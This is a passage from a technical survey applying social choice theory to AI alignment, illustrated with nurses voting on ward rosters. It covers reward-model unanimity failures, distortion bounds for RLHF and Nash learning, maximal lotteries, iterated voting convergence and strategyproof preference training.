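*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example that needs only one voter, adapted here to rosters. A nurse gives stability a weight of 0.5 and free weekends a weight of 1. Roster P has one more unit of stability than roster Q. Roster R has 0.1 units less stability than Q but 0.1 units more free weekends.

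| Roster | Stability | Free weekends | Her utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.094 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nurse answers every question correctly, so the data contain P over Q, P over R and R over Q. The reward model is linear, and its squared weights must add up to 1. The best fit weights stability at about 0.998 and free weekends at about 0.055, which puts Q above R. Two of the three comparisons involve P, whose advantage is mostly stability. R and Q are so similar that getting their order wrong barely worsens the fit, while moving weight from stability to weekends would lower the probability the model assigns to P being preferred.

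Because the weights are limited, putting more weight on one feature leaves less for the others. Ge and colleagues impose no such limit, but disagreement between voters has a similar effect, because confident predictions fit the data poorly when many people disagree. Their construction starts with three options whose two features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). If two thirds of the voters rank them in that order and the rest in the reverse order, the best-fitting scores are 0.94, 0.47 and 0. These scores are exactly proportional to the first feature, so the second gets no weight.

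Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each option. The copy of (0, 0) has slightly less of the first feature and, by an even smaller amount, more of the second. Both groups prefer the copy, one because it dislikes the first feature and the other because it cares far more about the second. But the fit gives almost no weight to the second feature, so it scores the original higher. Ge and colleagues prove that this kind of failure affects every fitting method that minimises a loss of the usual convex shape, including Bradley–Terry.

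Using majority labels only partly solves the problem. If majorities rank all the options consistently, and some linear model can reproduce that ranking, fitting to the majority labels will recover it. But Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only majority labels and must give a linear output will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. This can happen because a linear model may be unable to satisfy all the majorities at once, and a label doesn't show whether the majority was 5 out of 9 or all 9.

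The paper's own method builds the ranking one place at a time. It considers only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the options that can still come first, it picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills each later place the same way. A computer can do this efficiently, and the result respects consistent majorities. If the winner moves up in somebody's ranking, it stays the winner. However, the method needs to know which preferences are unanimous, and it replaces the loss minimisation that current training is built on.

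Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether developers can keep that training and restore unanimity by changing something else. Using a more flexible reward model isn't enough, because unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its parameters. They instead propose choosing the comparisons more carefully. For linear rewards, they show that this restores unanimity in an idealised setting where the differences between compared options are all the same size and point equally often in every direction.

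This works for the Bradley–Terry loss because, when the comparisons have no preferred direction, each voter's answers pull the fitted weights straight towards that voter's own weights. These pulls add up, so the fitted weights point in the same direction as the average of the voters' weights, with each voter's weights first rescaled to the same length. If every voter prefers R to Q, the fitted weights therefore rank R above Q too.

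The fit can still go against the majority. In the earlier example of nurses split 60–40 between stability and weekends, it allows trades that 60% would reject. Hollender and Kraiczy likewise find that their condition does not guarantee agreement with a consistent majority. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the group wants majority decisions or high average utility.

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters even though large groups almost never agree, because the voters could also be a handful of written principles. If a developer trains a chatbot to be helpful and non-toxic, violating unanimity means that a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another can get the higher reward. Their fix would require the developer to control which responses get compared, because real responses are unlikely to differ equally in every direction.

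### How much average utility a rule can lose

Anonymous comparisons aren't enough to identify the option with the highest average utility (see the previous section), but a voting rule might still come close to that utility. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility that the rule achieves. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

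In classical models, people always choose the option they prefer, even if they barely care. With m options, the distortion of every rule that doesn't use chance then grows at least as fast as m², and the Borda count's distortion has no finite limit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) obtains much better bounds by assuming that people answer more randomly when they care less. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η is the sharpness of choice. At η = 4.6, a person who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time.

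If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

when there are many options. This is close to η/2 when η is large, and about 2.34 when η is 4.6. To see where it comes from, suppose that 19% of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At η = 4.6, every pairwise vote splits 50–50. Option a has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but nothing in the votes distinguishes a from the rest. With hundreds of options, the rule will almost certainly pick one that is 2.3 times worse.

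Asking each person several questions could in principle reveal option a, because its supporters' answers are correlated. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any rule that gives a probability of at most 1/m to an option that loses all its head-to-head contests. Most respectable voting rules have this property.

RLHF's worst-case distortion is higher than D. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the trained model puts all its probability on the Borda winner, whose worst-case distortion is at most D² and, for large η, at least about η. At η = 4.6, the paper's formulas give a worst case between about 3.1 and 5.5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion in this setting.

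The results also apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, has ranked the models by a Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could therefore be considerably less useful on average than another. The site also showed new and highly ranked models more often, which further weakens the guarantee.

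### What the penalty for drift does to RLHF

Gölz and colleagues prove that the usual penalty for drift makes RLHF's worst case much worse, because distortion can then grow exponentially with η. Their proof uses three responses, and we can follow it with η = 10.

| Response | Utility for 1 person in 2,200 | Utility for everyone else | Average utility | Votes against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.035% |
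| Y | 1 | 0 | 0.00045 | 0.050% |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.9995 | – |

X is about 220 times better than Y on average. But Z beats both almost every time, and Y does slightly better against Z than X does because Y's few supporters feel strongly. If Z comes up ten thousand times as often as the others, the fitted scores depend almost entirely on how each response does against Z, so Y scores higher than X.

This would do no harm if the trained model could produce Z. But suppose the starting model writes X half the time, Y half the time and Z almost never. The penalty then keeps the trained model from writing Z but lets it shift freely between X and Y. RLHF trains the model to write Y, which loses a factor of about 220.

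The example requires a large mismatch, since most of the comparisons involve a response that the starting model rarely writes. Developers would avoid this mismatch by taking both responses in each comparison from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can be in that case, and the only known lower bound is about η. They prove that the distortion has no limit, whatever the value of η, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

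All these bounds assume that everybody's utilities fit on the same scale from 0 to 1 and that everybody answers with the same sharpness. They also describe the worst possible population, so they don't predict the loss on a real ward.

### Maximal lotteries

Choosing by maximal lottery achieves the bound D exactly. A lottery chooses among the options at random, and it is maximal if no other lottery beats it in expected majority margin. Every group has at least one maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it with certainty, so the original ward gets roster B.

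Chance comes in when majorities form a cycle. In the cyclic ward, A beats B by a margin of 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three rosters. The lottery must at least break even against each one:

- Against A, it gains 1 vote when it draws C and loses 1 when it draws B, so c − b ≥ 0.
- Against B, it gains 1 when it draws A and loses 3 when it draws C, so a − 3c ≥ 0.
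- Against C, it gains 3 when it draws B and loses 1 when it draws A, so 3b − a ≥ 0.

Together these give 3b ≥ a ≥ 3c ≥ 3b, so a = 3b = 3c. The lottery draws A with probability 60%, and B and C with 20% each. A has the largest share because C, the only roster that beats it, loses heavily to B. If all three margins in the cycle were equal, each roster would get a third.

It takes only a few lines to prove that the lottery's distortion is at most D. Consider how much one person's vote can favour x over y. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is η/4, and a straight line from the middle to the point for a utility difference of 1 has the smaller slope σ(η) − ½. Since utilities are never negative, the person's chance of choosing x over y, minus ½, is at most

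(η/4) × u(x) − (σ(η) − ½) × u(y).

The expression is linear in the utilities, so the same bound applies to the average over all people. Let x come from the maximal lottery and let y be the option with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half of the votes against y, so the expression can't be negative. The highest average utility is therefore at most D = (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½) times the lottery's.

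Maximal lotteries also handle exact copies well, because the copies share the original's probability. The effect of near-copies is less predictable. Suppose five of the nine nurses prefer a near-copy of A to A itself for a trivial reason, such as a clearer font, and the near-copy does exactly as well as A against B and C. A's entire 60% probability can then move to the near-copy. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can affect the lottery however similar they are to the original.

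### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to a language model. A policy here means the probabilities with which the model gives its possible responses. Write P(π beats π′) for the probability that people prefer a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The method looks for the policy

π\* = the π that maximises the minimum, over all π′, of P(π beats π′).

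This describes a game in which two policies each produce a response, and the policy whose response people prefer wins. If the system can list all possible responses to a prompt, the solution is the maximal lottery, which a computer can find by linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of inequalities like the three above.

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so developers use self-play instead. The model generates responses, a learned preference model predicts which of them people would choose, and training makes the winners more likely. On the cyclic ward, self-play could start with equal probabilities. B does best against that mixture, so its probability rises. A then gains because it beats B, and C gains next because it beats A. With small steps, the probabilities circle around the solution, and their average over many rounds approaches 60%, 20% and 20%.

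The preference model predicts a separate result for each pair, so it can represent a cycle, which a single score per response cannot. Self-play is repeated, but it differs from repeated voting by proxies because the opponents are versions of the same policy and the preferences that decide each contest stay fixed.

Developers can also add the usual penalty for drift to both sides of the game. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is still at most D, compared with the best policy that drifts no further. The same proof works because that best policy is one of the opponents the solution must at least tie with. The guarantee holds whichever pairs people compare, as long as every pair has some chance of coming up and there are enough answers.

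| Method | Worst-case distortion without a penalty | Worst-case distortion with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about η, at most of order η² | At least exponential in η |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About η/2 | About η/2 |

### Decisions that should not depend on chance

A random policy may be hard to accept for some decisions. The bound on distortion applies to the average over many draws, but the nurses have to work the one roster that is drawn. If the lottery draws C, they may reasonably ask why the ward should get a roster that loses to B by 6 votes to 3. They would also need a way to check that the draw was honest.

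Repeated decisions make this easier, since the ward could use A for three months out of five and B and C for one month each. But a hospital choosing where to build its only emergency department can't alternate between sites. Choosing by chance can also mean treating like cases differently. If a chatbot uses a lottery to choose its answer to a contested question about medical treatment, two patients with the same condition may get opposite advice, and neither will know that the difference came from a random draw.

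However, a fixed choice is also somewhat arbitrary when there is a cycle, because the ward would have to justify breaking it at one point rather than another. A lottery at least gives every option in the cycle some chance. Drawing lots seems most reasonable when all the options are tolerable and the stakes are similar, as when two nurses both want Christmas off. If an option would seriously harm somebody, the ward could exclude it before any vote or draw.

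### Voting on whole policies

So far, the options have been separate rosters or responses. But a scheduling system follows a policy that determines what it does in every situation, such as when someone falls ill or two people ask for the same weekend. The Borda count requires counting how many policies a nurse ranks below a given one, which nobody can do because there are infinitely many policies.

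*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) replaces counting with measuring volume. It describes a policy by how often it leads to each action in each situation. A person's total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the frequencies of all possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. The policies that a nurse likes less than a given one fill part of this shape, and the fraction of the volume they fill shows how highly she ranks that policy. Multiplying her utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change this fraction.

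If the ward only has to choose among rosters A, B and C once, each policy is a set of three probabilities, and the policies form a triangle with a roster at each corner. In the earlier table of utilities, the first four nurses are indifferent between B for certain and a draw that gives A with probability 20% and C otherwise. The policies they like less than B lie on one side of a straight line from corner B to that draw, and they fill 20% of the triangle. For the three nurses who rank C first, the policies they like less than B fill 50% of the triangle.

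The volume version of the Borda count adds up these fractions. A gets 4, B gets 4.3 and C gets 4, the same as under range normalisation. But the vote also covers mixtures, and a policy that draws A, B and C with probabilities of about 21%, 51% and 28% gets 4.85. This method therefore chooses a lottery even though B is the Condorcet winner, so the objection to chance applies to it in more cases than to maximal lotteries.

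Alamdari and colleagues adapt other voting methods in the same way. In approval voting, each person approves a top fraction of the volume, and the policy with the most approvals wins. The proportional veto core lets a group block policies in proportion to its size, so a third of the nurses can rule out roughly the third of the volume they like least. The goal of quantile fairness is a policy that ranks as high as possible for every person. On the ward, always choosing B gives the first four nurses a result they prefer to only 20% of the policies. Drawing each roster with equal probability raises their figure to 55% and gives everyone else 50%.

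Volumes depend on how the designer describes the options, so adding a duplicate can change the result here as well. If the system adds an exact copy of A, the triangle becomes a pyramid with four corners. The first four nurses now prefer B to only 4% of the policies, because mixtures that contain some version of A fill much more of the space. Among the policies that choose one roster with certainty, C gets 4.5, B gets 4.41 and each version of A gets 4, so C overtakes B even though no nurse's preferences have changed.

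## Proofs about strategic reporting and repeated voting

The most studied form of repeated voting is iterated plurality. Everyone first names their favourite option. One voter at a time may then switch to another option, but only if the switch immediately produces a winner she prefers. The vote ends when nobody can make such a switch.

In the nurses' original profile, the first count is A 4, C 3 and B 2, and both of B's supporters prefer C to A. If ties go to C, one of them switches to C. C then wins with a count of A 4, C 4 and B 1, and no voter can get a better result by switching alone. If ties go to A, no voter can improve the first result by switching alone, so A wins. Neither run elects B, the Condorcet winner.

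Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, explain results like this through potential winners, meaning the current winner and any option that one more vote would make win. If voting starts from honest ballots, an option that isn't a potential winner at the start can never become one. B starts two votes behind A, so it can't win. If there are exactly two potential winners, voting ends with the one that more voters prefer to the other, which is why C wins when ties favour it. Iterated plurality therefore resolves near-ties and ignores every option that starts further behind.

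When three options are close, the order in which voters change their votes can affect which option wins. In another of Kavner and Xia's examples, three voters rank the options A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, one ranks them B, A, C, and three rank them C, B, A. Each option starts with three votes, and A wins because ties are broken alphabetically. If one of C's supporters moves first, she switches to B, and B wins. If one of the voters who rank B, C, A moves first, she switches to C. The voter who ranks B, A, C then switches to A, which retakes the lead, but B's remaining supporter switches to C, and C wins.

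In *On Iterative Voting Outcomes in Plurality Elections*, Mousseau, Surugue and colleagues prove that for any number of options above three, there are elections in which every option can win under some order of moves. Such elections seem to be rare. The researchers generated random elections with up to 15 voters and five options, and kept those in which at least one voter could move. Most had only one possible final winner, and about a fifth had two.

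### When the vote settles

Reshef Meir and colleagues proved in 2010 that iterated plurality always ends. Meir (2017), in *Iterative Voting*, gives a short proof for votes that start from honest ballots:

1. A voter who supports the current winner prefers it to every other potential winner, so she never leaves it.
2. The winning score therefore never falls. Options that gain no votes can't catch up, so the set of potential winners can only shrink.
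3. Each voter already supports her favourite potential winner or an option that can no longer win. When she switches, she must therefore accept an option she likes less than the one she leaves.

With m options, a voter can switch to an option lower in her own ranking at most m − 1 times. Nine nurses choosing among three rosters can therefore make at most 18 switches in total. The voting also ends if the starting ballots are dishonest, as long as each voter who switches votes for the option that her switch makes win.

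Without that last condition, the vote can continue forever. Meir gives an example in which one voter always names A, a second ranks the options A, B, C, and a third ranks them C, B, A. Ties go to A. The second voter starts by naming B and the third by naming C, so A wins a three-way tie. The third voter then switches to B, and B wins. The second voter can get A back by naming either A or her last choice, C, because naming C restores the three-way tie. If she names C, the third voter also switches to C, and C wins. The second voter then switches back to B, which returns all three to their starting votes.

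Simultaneous moves cause a different problem. Suppose one nurse votes for roster A, one ranks the rosters B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A, again with ties going to A. Honest ballots give each roster one vote, so A wins. Either nurse who ranks A last could defeat it by switching alone to the other's first choice. If both switch at once, they swap votes and A still wins. If they keep reacting at the same moment, they will swap forever, and the ward will keep the roster that two of the three nurses like least.

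Software proxies can easily update their votes all at once, which makes cycles a practical concern. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (Kloeckner, 2022) studies simultaneous updates, mainly under approval voting. Its examples include cycles that never elect the Condorcet winner even though one exists, and one that can elect an option most voters rank last. These cycles persist when only some of the voters update each round, provided that share is large enough. The winner can then depend on the number of rounds, or just on whether that number is odd or even. In the paper's simulations, such cycles were rare under one simple voting strategy, but they appeared for more than 15% of the preferences in some randomly generated sets when voters never approved their least-liked candidates.

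Giving voters unequal weights can also produce cycles under plurality. Among scoring rules, which award points by rank, only plurality and veto (where each person votes against one option) guarantee that the vote ends. The Borda count can fail with only two nurses. Suppose the first ranks the rosters A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and ties go to the roster that comes first alphabetically:

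| First nurse's ballot | Second nurse's ballot | Points for A, B, C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C, A | 2, 3, 1 | B |
| A, C, B | B, C, A | 2, 2, 2 | A |
| A, C, B | C, B, A | 2, 1, 3 | C |
| A, B, C | C, B, A | 2, 2, 2 | A |

The nurses start with honest ballots. At each step, only one of them can improve the result, and only one ballot gives her the best result she can get, so the cycle is unavoidable. After the last row, the second nurse returns to her honest ballot and the cycle repeats. Kavner and Xia list Copeland, maximin and Bucklin among the common non-scoring rules that can also fail to settle. A designer who wants repeated voting to end therefore has few standard rules to choose from, unless voters follow limits on how they change their ballots.

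### What repetition does to welfare

Repeated voting can settle on a bad result. The dynamic price of anarchy, which Simina Brânzei and colleagues introduced in 2013, measures how much worse the result of strategic moves can be than that of honest voting, in the worst case over voters' preferences and the order of moves. They showed that the final winner under iterated plurality has at most one first-place vote fewer than the honest winner. But first-place votes are a poor measure of welfare, because they leave out what everyone else thinks of the two options.

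Kavner and Xia instead give each person a utility that depends on the winner's place in her ranking, for example 1 for her first choice, 0.5 for her second and 0 for her last. Their proof leads to elections like this one, with 302 voters and ties going to A:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | A | C | B |
| 101 | B | A | C |
| 49 | C | A | B |
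| 51 | C | B | A |

A and B tie with 101 votes each, C has 100, and A wins the first count on the tie-break. C's supporters then switch one at a time, alternately giving B and A the lead. Only 49 of them prefer A to B, so B eventually wins by 151 votes to 150. Total utility drops from 176 to 126.5, because A was the second choice of B's supporters, while B was the last choice of almost half the electorate.

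Doubling the number of voters about doubles the loss. In general, if uᵢ is the utility of a person's i-th choice, the worst loss for n voters and m options lies between (u₂ − uₘ)(n/m − 2) and n × u₁ when n > 2m.

The average result is better if preferences are completely random. Suppose each voter is equally likely to have any of the possible rankings, independently of the others. Kavner and Xia prove that iterated plurality then raises expected total utility by at least a constant amount, whatever the order of moves. The proof sorts elections by the number of potential winners:

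- With one potential winner, nobody can change the result.
- The chance of exactly two is proportional to 1/√n. Supporters of the remaining options then decide between the two, and one side typically outnumbers the other by around √n people. Repetition elects the option that more of them prefer. When this changes the winner, total utility rises by an amount proportional to √n on average. Multiplying the gain by its probability gives a constant.
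- The chance of any particular four options being potential winners is proportional to 1/n^1.5. Even if the loss in such elections is proportional to n, its contribution to the average shrinks to zero. Three-way near-ties need a more careful calculation, but their contribution vanishes too.

The constant is the total gain for the whole electorate, so the guaranteed gain per person shrinks as the electorate grows. Meir also notes that in a large electorate, the first result is almost always an equilibrium and repeating the vote brings negligible benefit.

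Real preferences are rarely this random. Uniformly random rankings imply that no option is more popular than any other and that knowing someone's first choice doesn't help predict her second. Nurses on one ward share a workload and a building, and their rankings of the three rosters depend on where each roster falls between rigid and flexible.

A different distribution can reverse the theorem's conclusion. Suppose each voter in a large electorate has a 35% chance of ranking the options A > C > B, 35% of B > A > C, 12% of C > A > B, and 18% of C > B > A. When A narrowly leads B, repeated voting almost always replaces A with B, and average utility falls from about 0.59 to 0.44. When B narrowly leads, B almost always remains the winner, so no gains offset these losses. Near-ties occur with probability proportional to 1/√n, and each reversal lowers total utility by an amount proportional to n,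 so the expected total loss grows as √n. Kavner and Xia named other distributions as a direction for future work and published a further average-case analysis in 2024.

### How often the Condorcet winner wins

Mousseau and colleagues prove that repeated voting makes plurality more likely to elect a Condorcet winner, when there is one, under two models of random preferences. The proof assumes that there are enough voters compared with options and that every sequence of moves is equally likely. When exactly two options are potential winners and one of them is the Condorcet winner, repeated voting always elects it. A Condorcet winner that would have won the first vote can lose after repeated voting only if at least four options are potential winners, and such elections are much rarer.

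These gains don't help a compromise option with too few first-place votes. On the ward, B beats both other rosters head-to-head but is too far behind in first choices to benefit. Mousseau and colleagues also claim that an option that loses every head-to-head contest can never win an iterated vote. The ward is a counterexample when ties go to A. A loses to both B and C head-to-head, but it still wins because no voter can get a better result by changing their vote. The claim holds only if a rival is close enough to the leader for one voter's switch to make it win.

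In many other small elections, nobody can move either. If every possible division of nine first-place votes among three rosters is equally likely, their formula implies that the first result is final at least 65% of the time.

### Several questions at once

A ward might also vote separately on each feature of the roster, but this can produce a bad result even if everyone votes honestly. Kavner, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty*, give an example with three yes-or-no questions. One voter most wants yes on only the first two, one on only the first and third, and one on only the last two. Each question gets two votes for yes, so the majority result is yes to all three, which is the outcome every voter likes least.

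Letting people revise their votes could fix this, but the revisions may never end. In an example adapted from the paper, the ward votes on long shifts and on free weekends. One nurse wants long shifts only if weekends are not free. Another wants free weekends only if shifts are long. A third always votes for long shifts and against free weekends. Given the other votes, the first nurse's vote decides the shifts and the second's decides the weekends. When shifts are long, the second nurse votes for free weekends, so the first switches to short shifts. The second then votes against free weekends, the first returns to long shifts, and the cycle repeats.

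Kavner and colleagues prove that when every question has two answers, either of two conditions guarantees that the revisions end. One is that the questions can be ordered so that nobody's view on a question depends on later ones. The two nurses don't meet this condition, because each one's view depends on the question the other decides.

The other condition applies when voters know the current counts only roughly, and change a vote only if the change could help and could not hurt under any count they consider possible. The revisions then always end if voters are less uncertain about the question they are changing than about the others. In the researchers' experiments, cycles were common when voters knew the exact counts and almost disappeared when they were uncertain. More uncertainty ended the revisions sooner but reduced the gain in welfare. A designer could therefore show the proxies approximate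 counts, which would make the vote more likely to settle but the results somewhat worse.

### Demonstrations that cost something

The results so far concern voters who misreport their preferences on ballots. When proxies cast the ballots, people can instead try to influence what the proxies learn. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) models this with a robot that watches several people act, infers what each wants, and acts to maximise their total utility. Someone who expects this may act differently to mislead the robot.

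If the demonstrations matter little to people compared with what the robot does later, Gibbard's theorem applies to demonstrations just as it does to ballots. But if people have to live with what they demonstrate, they lose something each time they choose an option they don't want in order to misrepresent their preferences.

Suppose each nurse controls the ward's roster for some trial weeks. The system treats her most frequent choice as her vote, and the plurality winner then applies for 12 weeks, with ties going to C. One of B's supporters values a week of B at 0.5, C at 0.3 and A at 0.2. If everyone is honest, A wins. If she pretends to want C, C wins, and she gains 0.1 a week for 12 weeks, or 1.2 in total. But she loses 0.2 in each trial week she picks C instead of B. With three trial weeks, she needs to pick C twice and loses 0.4, so pretending leaves her better off. With ten, she needs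 to pick C six times and loses 1.2, which cancels her gain.

The model's general theorem compares the same two amounts. Let R be the value of a person's favourite option and Δ the smallest amount she loses by picking any other option. If the robot acts once after she makes T demonstrations, where T is greater than R / ((1 − γ)Δ), then always demonstrating her favourite is better for her than any strategy that demonstrates it less than a fraction γ of the time.

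Ensuring honesty this way can require trials that last much longer than the chosen option will be used. Nine nurses with ten trial weeks each need 90 weeks of trials to choose a roster for 12 weeks. Shorter trials protect only partly against misleading reports. In a case with three voters, three options and equal time for demonstration and use, requiring demonstrations instead of announcements removes the incentive to mislead in one ninth of all profiles and never creates a new incentive.

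Knowing everyone's favourite also isn't enough to maximise welfare. The paper therefore proposes a robot that refuses to repeat any choice a person has already made, so she has to reveal her second choice, then her third, and so on. If each person's utilities add up to 1, the robot's distortion with M options grows no faster than √(M log M).

### The price of strategyproof training

Annotators in RLHF can misreport their preferences without having to live with each answer they mark as better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. A labeler can answer as if she had different weights. In the worst case, one strategic labeler can make an existing training method produce a policy that is almost arbitrarily bad for the group. She answers as if she cared a great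 deal about a feature that matters to nobody, including herself, and this gives her influence over the whole policy.

Making the method fully strategyproof can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. To see why, suppose one of the nine nurses is a dictator. Her favourite roster is worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, while another is worth 0.99 to everybody. She picks her favourite, so average utility is 0.11 instead of 0.99. A system could avoid having a dictator by always choosing between the same two rosters, but both might be worth almost nothing to everyone.

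Their own method avoids this bound by assuming that the system can adjust the average amount of each feature independently within fixed limits. It estimates each labeler's weights and a margin of error, takes the median weight for each feature across labelers, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error. A nurse who already wants more stability than the median nurse can't raise the median by exaggerating. She could still gain something by manipulation because the estimates are uncertain, but the bound on her gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover the whole range of possible policies well.

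The paper also bounds the loss in welfare, and the bound falls to zero as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow suitably. But this can't hold for every population, because a median ignores how strong the preferences on either side are. Suppose four nurses give stability a weight of 1 and five give it a weight of −0.2. The total is 3 in favour of stability, but the median is −0.2, so the system minimises stability. The same would happen with nine thousand nurses in the same proportions. Using a median to protect against exaggeration therefore disadvantages people who really do care more.

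### Voting on each question separately

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* examines systems that answer a stream of two-way questions. Let α be the difference in features between the two answers to a question, and let p be the probability that the system chooses the first. The system's impact is the vector

ψ = average over questions of α × (p − ½).

If a person's utility is linear in the features, with weights θ, her welfare compared with tossing a coin is θ · ψ. Researchers can therefore compare methods by their effects on people, without examining the model's parameters.

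The paper proves that a method is strategyproof if it decides each question using only the votes on that question, and if switching a vote to an answer never makes that answer less likely. A nurse's vote on one question then can't affect the result of another, and only the side she takes counts, so she can't gain by exaggerating. The proof assumes that her total utility is the sum of her utilities from each question. This assumption fails for the nurse who wants long shifts only if weekends are not free, because her best vote on shifts depends on the result for weekends.

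One such method is random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. A developer can usually train a single model to have the same average effects, and can approximate them in the remaining cases. However, the worst-case distortion has no limit. Suppose one nurse prefers yes by 10 and eight others prefer no by 1 each. Yes is better overall by 2, but the method answers no eight times out of nine, which is worse than tossing a coin. The paper also applies the method to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. In these datasets, the method loses only a limited share of the best possible welfare, because weak majorities generally don't face such strong minorities.

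As a corollary, a model fitted to pooled answers by ordinary RLHF has the same impact as asking a random labeler each question, provided that training and use involve the same mix of questions. Pooled RLHF is therefore strategyproof if labelers always choose the answer they prefer. This is compatible with the result of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who consider systems that search for the policy with the highest estimated reward, whereas this model answers with the probabilities it has learned. Exaggerating can change which policy has the highest estimated reward even when it can't change a yes-or-no vote.

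The corollary also fails when honest labelers answer with some randomness. A nurse with a mild preference for stability might honestly choose it 60% of the time. If she instead chooses it every time, her preference counts as a strong one.

### Misleading one's own proxy

The ward example shows that people can sometimes have a reason to misreport their preferences to proxies that vote tactically, even though the software already looks for the best ballot. Suppose perfect proxies use iterated plurality, and ties go to B over A and to A over C. If all nine nurses are honest with their proxies, the count is A 4, C 3 and B 2. No proxy can get a winner its nurse likes better by switching its vote alone, so A stays the winner.

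Now suppose one of C's supporters convinces her proxy that she likes B best. The count becomes A 4, B 3 and C 2. The proxy of another C supporter can then switch to B, which ties B with A. B wins the tie, and nobody can get a better result by switching again. The nurse who misled her proxy gets her second choice instead of her last. If she had been honest, her proxy would not have switched from C to B for her, because that switch would not have changed the winner immediately.

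A proxy that looks further ahead could find this move itself, and so might SDM's proxies, which learn over many rounds which ballots get better results. That would remove this opportunity to gain by misreporting, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that others remain if the whole system is deterministic, at least three rosters can win and there is no dictator.

Randomness in the proxies' learning doesn't generally restore honesty either. In 1978, Gibbard extended his theorem to procedures that use chance. As *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* applies it, a procedure that gives everyone a best strategy must be a random mixture of procedures with only two possible results and procedures in which one person alone chooses from a set of lotteries. A repeated vote whose result depends on several people's ballots at once usually won't have this form.

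A test from the algorithmic impact paper lists, for each person, the results she could bring about by changing only her own report. A system is strategyproof if honest reporting always gets each person the result she likes best on her list. In the ward, the misleading nurse's list contains A and B. She prefers B, but the system gives her A when she is honest.

A nurse who wants to mislead her proxy has to know roughly how her colleagues will vote and how the system breaks ties, which is easier on a ward of nine than among millions of chatbot users. If the proxy learns from her actions, she also has to work shifts she dislikes each time she misleads it. If it learns from her approvals, she can mislead it by disapproving of a draft roster, which requires no such sacrifice. The system therefore becomes easier to mislead as it relies more on her approvals to correct for biases in her actions.

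## Simulations of voters that learn over repeated elections

The theorems on iterated plurality concern voters who see the current count and change their vote only if doing so immediately changes the winner. SDM's proxies would instead learn by trial and error which ballots lead to good results. Several researchers have simulated voters who learn this way.

### How a program learns to vote

A gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts has to decide when to keep playing the best one so far and when to try another. Computer scientists call this the multi-armed bandit problem. The simplest learning voters are programs that treat each possible ballot as a slot machine. For every ballot a, the program keeps an estimate q(a) of the reward it brings. In each round all the programs vote at once, and each gets a reward r that depends only on the winner. It then updates its estimate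 for the ballot it cast:

q(a) ← q(a) + (r − q(a)) / N(a)

N(a) is the number of times the program has cast that ballot, so q(a) is the average reward so far. The program learns nothing about the other ballots or the vote counts.

Suppose a proxy votes on behalf of one of the two nurses who rank the rosters B, C, A, with rewards of 1 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for A. The ward uses plurality voting, ties go to C, and the other eight proxies start by voting for their nurses' favourites.

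| Round | Her ballot | Other proxies | Winner | Reward | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Favourites | A | 0 | q(A) = 0 |
| 2 | B | Favourites | A | 0 | q(B) = 0 |
| 3 | C | Favourites | C, on the tie-break | 0.5 | q(C) = 0.5 |
| 4 | C | One of C's supporters tries B | A | 0 | q(C) = 0.25 |

Liekah, in *Multi-Agents Reinforcement Learning In Iterative Voting*, a master's thesis from 2019, describes three ways to choose the next ballot:

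- A greedy program casts the ballot with the highest estimate, here C.
- An ε-greedy program does the same with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks a ballot at random. If ε is 0.1, it names C 93% of the time, because a random pick can also land on C.
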